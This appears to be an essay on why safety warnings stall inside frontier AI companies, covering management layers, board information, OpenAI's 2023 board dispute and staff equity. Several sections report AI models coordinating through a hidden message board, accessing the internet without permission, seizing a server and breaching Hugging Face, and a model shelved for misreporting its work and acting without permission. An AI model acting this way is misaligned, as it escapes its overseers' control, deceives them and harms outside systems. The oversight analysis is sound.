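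Researchers have disagreed about whether more layers of management make this worse. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) predicted that a manager with more superiors would pass on more, because those superiors could catch any mistakes. Psychologists expected the opposite. Reitzig and Maciejovsky examined about 10,000 assessments of proposals for new products and processes at a large consumer goods company, and found cases where managers in steeper hierarchies passed on less. In a follow-up laboratory study, participants became much less willing to pass ideas up when they believed they had little control over the outcome. Fear of criticism for a mistake seemed to matter much less.

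That finding suggests that managers, like testers, may stay silent because they think speaking up is futile. But a manager who withholds a warning about a model may have to explain that decision after an accident, while one who withholds a good idea for a new shampoo probably never will. Middle managers might therefore forward warnings more readily than ideas, or take more care to leave no record of having received the warnings.

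Leaders may give too little weight to a warning even when it reaches them intact. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), by Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison, Naomi Rothman and Jack Soll, reports four studies. In one, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. In the other three, participants made a judgement, received advice and could then revise their judgement, and in two of these the researchers manipulated how much power participants had. People with more power took less advice in all four studies, apparently because they were more confident, and in the last study their final judgements were also less accurate.

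Nobody's job or safety depended on the judgements in these studies, and an experienced executive is sometimes right to overrule an adviser. But the studies give a reason to doubt that a direct line to the chief executive would be enough, since an executive may hear a tester's warning and still give it too little weight out of general confidence.

### What four managers do to a concern

Suppose a concern has to pass through four managers to reach the executives, and each manager passes on 70% of the concerns that deserve to go further. Only about 24% of those concerns (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would reach the executives, even though each manager could truthfully claim to pass on most of them. If each manager passed on 90%, about 66% would arrive.

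The calculation assumes that every concern is equally likely to be forwarded at every step. In practice, a concern that one manager finds hard to pass on will probably trouble the next manager too. Suppose that 50 of 100 concerns are straightforward, such as a failed test with a clear score, and each manager forwards 95% of them. The other 50 are awkward, like the tester's suspicion about the log gaps, and each manager forwards only 45%. The first manager still forwards 70% of all concerns, but after four managers, about 41 straightforward concerns and 2 awkward ones remain.

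The executives would see almost none of the strange, uncertain findings, and might reasonably conclude that their staff rarely had any. They would still seem better informed, because 43 concerns get through in total instead of 24.

Reitzig and Maciejovsky also explain that managers have less reason to send something to a boss who will probably not forward it, so one reluctant executive can make every manager below more reluctant. Staff can improve the odds by using a second route. If two independent routes each had a 24% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 42%. The gain would be much smaller if both routes led through the same executive.

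### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The percentages above are invented, and no frontier AI company has published real ones. But we can follow several real warnings in OpenAI's account of the months before July 2026. During those months, its models found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet without permission and eventually break into Hugging Face and other outside systems while trying to complete assigned tasks.

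According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an internal team saw a model taking part in the message exchange and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on its research network. The staff who responded traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the models in it were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

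Sustained heavy activity by the models then crashed the server they were using. On 5 July, responders found that the models had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed further suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

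Two employees had also warned top executives by email about poor monitoring months before the attack, and got a reply about release dates. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, who had seen the messages, reported the exchange for The New York Times in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. The employees said that the company added no security measures in response.

A longer version of the story in DT Next quoted a reply from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said that the company was committed to safety, took every report or concern seriously and had internal channels for raising safety issues. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. The quoted reply does not explain why executives had answered a question about monitoring with a release date.

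### Where each warning stopped

The May sighting failed partly at the first stage. The team noticed what the models were doing, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company did not yet understand what this implied for containing the models. It is not clear whether the team reported what it saw to anyone else.

On-call staff answered the alert of 27 June. Their decision not to stop the test might have been reasonable for a single odd event, since the test was meant to push models to attack software. Another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier, which would have given them more reason to stop, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they knew about it.

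What happened next is the clearest example of structural secrecy in the public record on OpenAI. On 27 June, the responders knew that the models had built a message board. According to OpenAI, eight days later neither the message board's existence nor the significance of the messages was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The information had failed to move up within a single part of the company. Nobody needed to hide it, because staff had already decided that the matter required no action, which is normally a good reason not to report something to a manager.

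OpenAI acted on the 5 July discovery but treated it mainly as a security problem. Staff removed exposed passwords, blocked the route the models had used, and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI has since acknowledged that behaviour like this does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. In July, the people repairing the server had a sensible answer to how the models got in, but they were not dealing with why models that were supposed to work separately had started to cooperate.

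The two employees' emails got much further, reaching top executives who understood the problem well enough to give a reason for not acting. The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because the executives made a decision, though it seems to have been a bad one. The employees had identified a real gap, since OpenAI's monitors for reading models' reasoning did not cover the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company improved that system with hindsight, so the monitors available in spring might have done less well.

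Being cut off from bad news therefore explains only part of what went wrong, although it may have made the executives' decision easier. They were weighing a general worry about monitoring against a release date, and that worry would have been much harder to put aside if they had known that models were already getting online without permission. The news story gives no exact date for the emails, so the executives may have replied before the team saw this happen in May. If so, what the team saw was a reason to reopen the question, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

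Two employees also told the reporters that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly each time. This is the employees' own account, and other concerns may have led to changes that nobody thought worth reporting to a newspaper.

Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. The story does not identify the executives who answered the emails or show whether Altman saw the emails. If the employees are right, Altman depended on a few people to tell him when a security problem was serious, and those people could have filtered warnings even without meaning to.

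Outside researchers had a similar experience. In July, the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to prove their point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. According to DT Next, his report sat in the official system until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly. Stuckey was willing to act on this report, but the official system had not brought it to him.

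In August, OpenAI accepted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the attack. Its technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A blog post published the same day used "should" instead of "could".

The company is writing clearer rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA did before the years that led to Challenger.

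### When the directors heard

Directors knew about the attack by the time the public did, or very soon afterwards. OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July disclosure that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee on the new controls it was putting in place. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review.

Much less is known about what the committee heard before then. OpenAI has not given the date directors first learned of the attack. It is also not known whether anyone told them about the May sighting, the 27 June alert or the loss of control over the server on 5 July. The employees' emails may never have gone beyond the executives who answered them.

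These gaps do not show that executives kept anything from the board. If the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board on 5 July, they could not have briefed directors on it. But the executives who received the emails could have told the committee that staff had asked for more monitoring and that management had refused, and directors could have asked why without reading a test log.

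### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI acted on bad news about a model it was about to sell. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on 28 September that it would not, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more inclined to push ahead with a task without asking permission.

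Researchers had raised these concerns during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", although it was less lazy about difficult tasks than earlier models.

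So a concern raised by testers led the company to give up a release. The most obvious change since spring was the Hugging Face attack, which had made it much harder to dismiss a warning as theoretical. OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. A week before the Astra announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after one of them got around its new internet restrictions.

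OpenAI had already begun to act on test results during the summer. In early August, when it could not rule out that the original Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused more work later that month, days after Anthropic insisted that Anthropic's own safeguards were good enough for it to continue (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI's executives could evidently slow down without waiting for their main rival.

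But the news about GPT-6.1 Astra was also much easier to pass on than the employees' emails had been. The testers could compare the model's results with its predecessor's, whereas the emails described something the company was failing to look for. A poor score changes little as it passes through four managers. Jain's job also gave the concern a senior owner, who could present it to other executives without anyone going over a manager's head.

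The decision probably also did less harm to OpenAI's business. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so customers already had a new model, and it hoped to train later models from the same base. A product that misleads its users is also bad for business. According to thezvi, Altman said on CNBC that the decision was part of the "normal course" of events because the model would not have been good for users. Better monitoring of internal tests, by contrast, would have slowed the company down without giving customers any visible benefit.

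The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will act on a clear test result, at least when the company is under scrutiny. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a vaguer worry from two employees. Companies also have more reason to announce that they held back a release than that they rejected a warning, so the public record probably makes them look more responsive than they usually are.

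New rules may eventually help with the vaguer worries. On the day of the Astra announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The guidelines include a place for staff to dissent by setting out how the run might go wrong. Several senior people should each be able to veto a run, and its managers should answer for its safety in their performance reviews, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

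The performance reviews address one reason leaders don't hear bad news, because a manager whose bonus or promotion depends only on speed has little reason to forward a warning. Written dissents could also preserve a tester's doubts that a summary would leave out. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release.

OpenAI's proposal would give vetoes to the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Thezvi would also give them to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the veto holders are not all at one level of management. Under OpenAI's version, a tester with an awkward finding would still have to get it to one of three senior people and persuade that person to use the veto.

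## How executives shape what the board hears

In managed communication, executives deliberately choose what directors hear, when, in what form and from whom. For example, a chief executive might read the tester's whole memo but have the directors' papers report only "Logging reliability 99.25%". The bad news has reached him, and he has decided how much of it the board will get.

### Ways to manage what directors know

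The simplest way for executives to shape what the board hears is to choose what goes into the directors' papers, which could cover eleven tests that the model passed and leave out the log gaps. Telling directors late can have the same effect, since directors who learn about the gaps two days after the release can no longer delay the release. Executives can also choose how to present the news, as with the 99.25% figure.

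An executive can also tell different people different things. He might tell a director that the security team is satisfied, the security team that the board wants the release, and the tester that both have looked into her memo. This works as long as those people seldom talk to each other. Finally, he can control who speaks to directors, for instance by sending the head of product to present the test results and asking staff to clear any contact with the board first. If Leopold Aschenbrenner's account is right, the warning he got for sending directors his security memo was an example. Controlling access protects the other methods, because a director who talked to the tester for ten minutes would probably notice them.

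Executives can do most of this without lying, which means saying something they believe is false in order to mislead. Reporting that 99.25% of the runs left complete records is true, but it misleads almost as well as the lie that all 400 did. A director who later finds the memo can prove the lie by comparing two documents, but would find it much harder to prove that an executive chose a true figure for a bad reason. Giving people different versions comes closest to lying, since contradictory versions can't all be true.

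Managing what the board hears is also hard to distinguish from the summarising that every board needs. An honest summariser tries to keep any information that might change a director's decision, whereas an executive who is managing the board removes such information because it might change the decision. One test is whether the executive would mind a director reading the original memo.

Another test is whether the omissions mostly favour one side. Suppose an auditor finds 20 important facts missing from a year of board papers, and all 20 would have counted against a release. If the omissions were innocent and each was equally likely to favour either side, the chance of all 20 favouring release would be about one in a million. But an executive who sincerely believes in a release will also tend to find the facts against it unimportant, so a lopsided pattern is good evidence of bias but weaker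 evidence of intent to mislead.

### Why a stricter board may learn less

Adams and Ferreira (2007) argued in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that making a board tougher and more independent can backfire as a remedy. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it relies on him for much of the information it needs to do either. If he is open with directors, he gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for them to overrule him.

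Adams and Ferreira (2005) set out the full mathematics in an earlier working paper. In their model, a company has to choose one project from a vast number, and the chief executive may be the only person who knows which group of projects is worth investigating. Directors are part-time and can investigate only one group, so they learn nothing useful without his help. If he tells them where to look, they can work out which project is best for shareholders, and they then try to impose it. If they fail, he keeps control of the decision and hears their advice. He likes having the advice, but he also likes being in charge and prefers a slightly different project from the one that is best for shareholders.

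In a simple version with invented numbers, the chief executive gains 3 from good advice and loses 10 if the board interferes. If telling the board adds a probability *p* that it will interfere, his expected gain from telling it is 3 − 10*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 30%. He therefore tells the board when *p* is 20%, for an expected gain of 1, but keeps quiet when it is 40%, because he would expect to lose 1.

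Here *p* is the extra chance of interference that comes from telling the board, and the total chance may be higher. A board that would interfere half the time anyway, and 60% of the time once informed, adds only 10 percentage points, so he would still talk to it. The full condition for disclosure is

*A* − *p*(*b* − *s*) ≥ 0,

where *A* is the value to him of better advice and *b* is the value of staying in control. The small term *s* appears because directors who overrule him will at least choose a better project if they know what they are doing. In the example, *A* is 3 and *b* − *s* is 10. Adams and Ferreira show that *p* rises in proportion to the board's independence, so there can be a level of independence above which the chief executive stops sharing what he knows.

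A lenient board can stop more bad projects than a strict one if the chief executive tells it more. Suppose that, across 100 decisions, everything he knows would lead a lenient board to step in on 20 and a strict board on 40. If he tells the lenient board everything and the strict board nothing, the lenient board steps in 20 times because of what he said, and the strict board never does.

Adams and Ferreira find that friendly boards are better only in some cases. If the chief executive cares little about control, he will tell even a fully independent board everything. If he would talk only to a very friendly board, shareholders may do better with a strict board that knows less. But when directors have hardly any other way of learning what he knows, shareholders in the model always choose a board he will talk to. This result is uncomfortable for AI companies, whose directors depend on executives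 for almost all their technical information. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) reaches a similar result for boards that cannot commit in advance to how they will act, but finds that a somewhat antagonistic board may be best when it can commit.

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive is the directors' only source inside the company, so there are no testers. He can withhold information but not falsify it. Adams and Ferreira also judge the outcome by how much shareholders gain, and what benefits shareholders may not be safe for the public. They accept that it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards.

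The result changes a good deal if staff might also talk to the board. Suppose directors discover a quarter of what the chief executive withholds, and that he loses 12 in trust each time. Withholding then carries an average penalty of 3, so he gains 6 − 10*p* by being open and will tell the board as long as *p* is below 60%. A board with its own sources can therefore be stricter and still hear from him.

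### What OpenAI's directors say they did not hear

The best-documented dispute over what executives told the board of a frontier AI company concerns OpenAI between 2022 and November 2023. At the end of that period, the board had three executives (Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist) and three independent directors (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the independent directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board, announcing that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Altman returned as chief executive within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

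Toner gave her reasons on a podcast six months later. She said Altman had made the board's job very difficult for years by withholding information from directors, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Hetzner (2024) reported her remarks in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* and got no reply from OpenAI.

Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had a reason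 to help his case. But Toner had already said much the same in public.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's return, responded in The Economist in 2024 to Toner's statement that directors found out about ChatGPT's launch afterwards. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. This helps explain why executives might not have thought the launch worth a board discussion, and hardly anyone foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become. But it does not contradict Toner's statement.

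The claim about safety approvals is more serious because it concerns a false statement. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to review models before release. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that when the directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, Altman told them the panel had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Altman may have been confused about which ones the panel had approved, but Toner caught the error only because she asked. Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims in general terms, and Altman does not appear to have answered this one in detail.

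According to Hagey, neither Altman nor Brockman told the board during a six-hour meeting that the early test of GPT-4 in India, the unapproved Bing trial Daniel Kokotajlo had complained about, had missed a review. The independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after the meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test at the 2026 trial. She said the model did not pose a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones.

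Microsoft has confirmed the breach, but Altman and OpenAI do not seem to have publicly explained why directors did not hear of it from them. Not telling the board was managed communication only if Altman or Brockman knew about the breach by then and expected directors to care. It could also have been an oversight, or they may have judged that a small trial by a partner did not need the board's attention.

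Toner also said Altman had not told directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI said that it had put the fund in his name to get started quickly, that the arrangement was temporary, and that he had no financial interest in it.

The last dispute concerned who would sit on the board. In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her out. Sutskever also objected to the paper. He testified that he found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, that he discussed her leaving with Altman, and that he supported the idea at least at one point. A chief executive may reasonably complain about a director who praises a competitor, but if he tries to remove her by misreporting one director's views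 to another, he is giving people different versions of events.

In May 2026, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman under oath about the former directors' accusations. Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

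### Sutskever's 52-page memo

By autumn 2023 the independent directors had their own worries, and Sutskever gave them a much fuller case against Altman. He described this in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, published online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. After he talked to the independent directors about Altman, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

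Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy kept the discussions going, but it also meant nobody asked Altman for his side.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he waited until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six. Sutskever and the three independent directors then made up a majority of four.

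His wait shows a drawback of friendly boards that Adams and Ferreira's model leaves out. A friendly board may hear more from a chief executive, but it will probably hear less from people with complaints about him. Sutskever was a co-founder and a director who had a vote and could speak to the rest of the board, but he still thought it pointless to raise the matter, and a tester would have had far less reason to try.

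Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She had also told him that Altman had lost an earlier job, as head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with him. He also did not ask Brockman about Murati's statement that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. Sutskever had fully believed Murati, and when a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he replied, "It didn't occur to me."

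In the part of the memo about GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. In 2025 he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and he said he had only thought he knew Altman's position on it. He did not withdraw his view of Altman, but he said he had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

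Murati has since said, in recorded testimony played at the trial, that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. According to a Verge report carried by TechYes (2026), Murati had checked with Kwon after speaking to Altman. Her testimony is much better evidence than Sutskever's summary of her account, because she took part in both conversations. But it concerns what Altman told an executive, so it does not show what he told the board of directors.

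Screenshots are also stronger than hearsay, since a genuine text message from Altman is evidence no matter who passes it on. But someone still has to choose which messages to pass on. The directors suspected that Altman was controlling what they heard, and to check this they relied heavily on messages selected by another executive, Murati. She may have chosen fairly, but the board could not know that without talking to other people. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that directors speak to two of his colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether any director did.

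### The trial testimony and the verdict

Murati's main complaint in 2026 was that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said that he had set executives against one another and sometimes deceived her. Sutskever had earlier said in his deposition that Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Not all of this was necessarily lying, since a chief executive who dislikes confrontation may let two rivals each think he has sided with them.

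In recorded testimony, McCauley said she had voted to remove Altman because a pattern of lies and deception had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Jurors also heard Toner explain the decision. Former directors and executives described Altman as resisting the board's oversight, according to Gold and Delouya. By describing a culture, McCauley extended the accusation beyond the boardroom. If staff see their chief executive mislead directors without consequences, they may become less truthful in their own reports.

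Nearly everyone who testified had something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, which would give him a reason to go easy on the company. Altman was defending his job and his reputation.

The court did not decide whether Altman had misled the board, so the outcome of the trial did not clear him of it. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, and the judge had warned lawyers not to turn the trial into a debate about AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. On 18 May 2026, the jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted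 it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to look into the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

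WilmerHale found that the earlier board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Taylor told reporters that the earlier directors had acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

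OpenAI did not publish the report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. The summary covers none of the disputed incidents individually and contains no finding on whether Altman gave directors false information about safety approvals, or why he did not tell them about India. WilmerHale did conclude that the board's announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. That announcement accused Altman of a lack of candour, so the firm accepted that this was the directors' real reason, which is different from finding that the accusation was true.

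The statement that product safety played no part is compatible with the complaints about skipped safety reviews, because a director can think GPT-4 is safe enough and still object to false information about who has reviewed it. The directors' main complaint was that they could no longer believe what Altman told them. This matters for every later safety concern, because a board that distrusts its chief executive cannot rely on him when he reports that a dangerous model is under control.

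### Did Altman deceive the board?

On one reading, Altman kept directors in the dark, sometimes by telling them things that were untrue, until they could no longer do their job. The safety approvals are the strongest evidence for this, because Toner could compare Altman's statement with the record. Murati, who held a different position from Toner, also reported that Altman claimed a clearance GPT-4 Turbo did not have, which makes an honest mistake less likely. Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all described dishonesty, which adds some support, though Sutskever relied so much on Murati that the two are not fully independent witnesses.

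The other reading puts more weight on the directors' failings. They had the legal power to demand documents, question staff and hire an investigator, but they dismissed Altman without a full inquiry. Sutskever blamed the rush on their inexperience "in board matters". On this view, they were part-time directors of a company that had suddenly become very large, and they mistook a disorganised and evasive management style for a campaign of deception. The ChatGPT launch fits this reading quite well, because Altman may have thought it too minor to mention.

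The directors also explained Altman's dismissal poorly. Murati testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed directors for a fuller justification, even though she had supplied the screenshots. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites a report by Karen Hao that Murati told staff in 2023 she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas. Someone may doubt a chief executive and still think that dismissing him overnight would wreck the company. Sutskever recalled that when executives told directors OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Her answer had some logic for the director of a nonprofit, but it was unlikely to persuade people who had spent years building the company.

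In *The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*, thezvi argues that the dispute was mostly about lying and management and had little to do with AI safety. He thinks Altman's removal would have worked if the directors had explained their reasons from the start and Murati and Sutskever had backed them in public. Nobody can test this. Detailed examples might have persuaded staff, but they would also have exposed Murati as the source of many, and Altman could have disputed the ones nobody had checked.

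The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports much of both. Altman very probably gave the board an incomplete picture, and on the published evidence he made at least one false statement to it about a safety review. Whether he meant to deceive is less certain. The directors had good reason to distrust him, but they built a weak case for removing him and then hardly presented it. Their secrecy contributed to both problems. They kept Altman uninformed because they expected him to interfere, so they could not check his colleagues' claims against his answers.

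Directors could do some of their checking openly. When Altman told them that the safety panel had approved all three additions to GPT-4, Toner asked for the paperwork, which she could do without accusing him of anything or winning a vote.

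## How ownership, pay and staff bargaining power affect dissent

Sutskever and the three independent directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Frontier AI companies depend on people with scarce skills and pay many of them largely in shares. Staff therefore have more power over their employers than most workers do, and a larger financial stake in their employers' success.

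### How staff shares work

An AI company typically promises a new researcher a number of shares that vest, meaning the researcher receives them gradually, often over four years, while still employed there. Someone who resigns or loses the job normally keeps the vested shares and forfeits the rest. Suppose the tester in the invented example was promised $4 million in shares when she joined, with a quarter vesting each year. After one year she owns $1 million in shares and would forfeit the other $3 million if she resigned or was fired.

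Even vested shares may be hard to turn into money. A private company's shares aren't traded on a stock exchange, so staff usually have to wait until the company arranges a sale. In 2025, when Anthropic was still private, it offered to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that they could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person. Someone with $10 million in shares could sell $2 million and still have $8 million tied up in the company. OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025.

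A few researchers earn far more than the tester. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, some with favourable vesting schedules.

### Why shares could silence staff or free them

If the tester thinks her memo carries a 3% risk of dismissal, her $3 million of unvested shares gives it an expected cost of $90,000. Her vested shares could also lose value if the release slips. On this view, equity gives staff a reason to keep quiet that gets stronger as the company becomes more valuable.

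The same facts could support the opposite prediction, that wealth and scarce skills make it easier to speak up or leave. If a rival would give the tester $2.5 million in new shares to replace those she lost, the expected cost of the memo falls to $15,000. Someone who has already sold enough shares to live on may care little about even that. This prediction holds only if rivals are willing to hire someone with a reputation for objecting.

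Shares also give staff a reason to prevent disasters, since a disaster could ruin the company, but for most people this reason is weak. If a tester owns $1 million of a company worth $1 trillion, and her memo about a safety problem saves the company $1 billion, her share of the saving is $1,000, yet she would bear the whole risk of speaking up. The share price also would not reflect harm to people outside the company unless the company had to pay for it.

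There is some evidence that equity discourages employees from raising concerns. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied American companies that had misreported their finances. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting, and those that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. But this is a correlation, and an employee who knows of a fraud is in a different position from a tester who suspects that a model is hiding its failures.

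It is hard to tell from staff share sales whether equity deters staff from raising concerns or wealth frees them to do so, because a sale leaves them with more cash and less at stake, and both should make them more outspoken. A rise in the share price while nobody can sell would be more informative, because staff would be richer on paper but have more to lose. They should then raise fewer concerns if equity deters them and more if wealth frees them. Another useful comparison is between people with equal unvested shares but different job prospects elsewhere, such as a famous researcher and a policy analyst. A company could make both comparisons from its own records, but no frontier AI company appears to have published one.

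### Who controls the five companies

| Company | Who elects directors | Main investors | What staff own | Who can outvote whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft, SoftBank and other private investors, and the Foundation itself | Shares they can sell when OpenAI allows it | Investors and staff cannot outvote the Foundation on who sits on the board |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; shareholders elect the rest | Amazon, Google and, since November 2026, the public | Listed shares, mostly not yet sellable, and votes on a few special matters | The founders outvote all other shareholders on general matters; founders and staff together can overrule the trust |
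| Alphabet | Shareholders | Its founders and large investment funds | Mainly shares without votes | The two founders together outvote everyone else |
| Meta | Shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg and large investment funds | Ordinary listed shares | Zuckerberg outvotes everyone else |
| SpaceX | Shareholders | Elon Musk, earlier private backers and, since June 2026, the public | Shares and options | Musk's extra votes concentrate power in his hands |

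Ownership and control are largely separate at all five companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its Foundation held about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. Later investment has changed these percentages, but the Foundation keeps control through special rights to appoint and remove the company's directors. Since nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, they mostly hold this power over themselves. The Foundation could still legally dismiss Altman again. Fried, a critic, told Fortune (2026) that its directors were no more constrained than those of 2023. He did not expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, but thought the structure had to work for their successors too.

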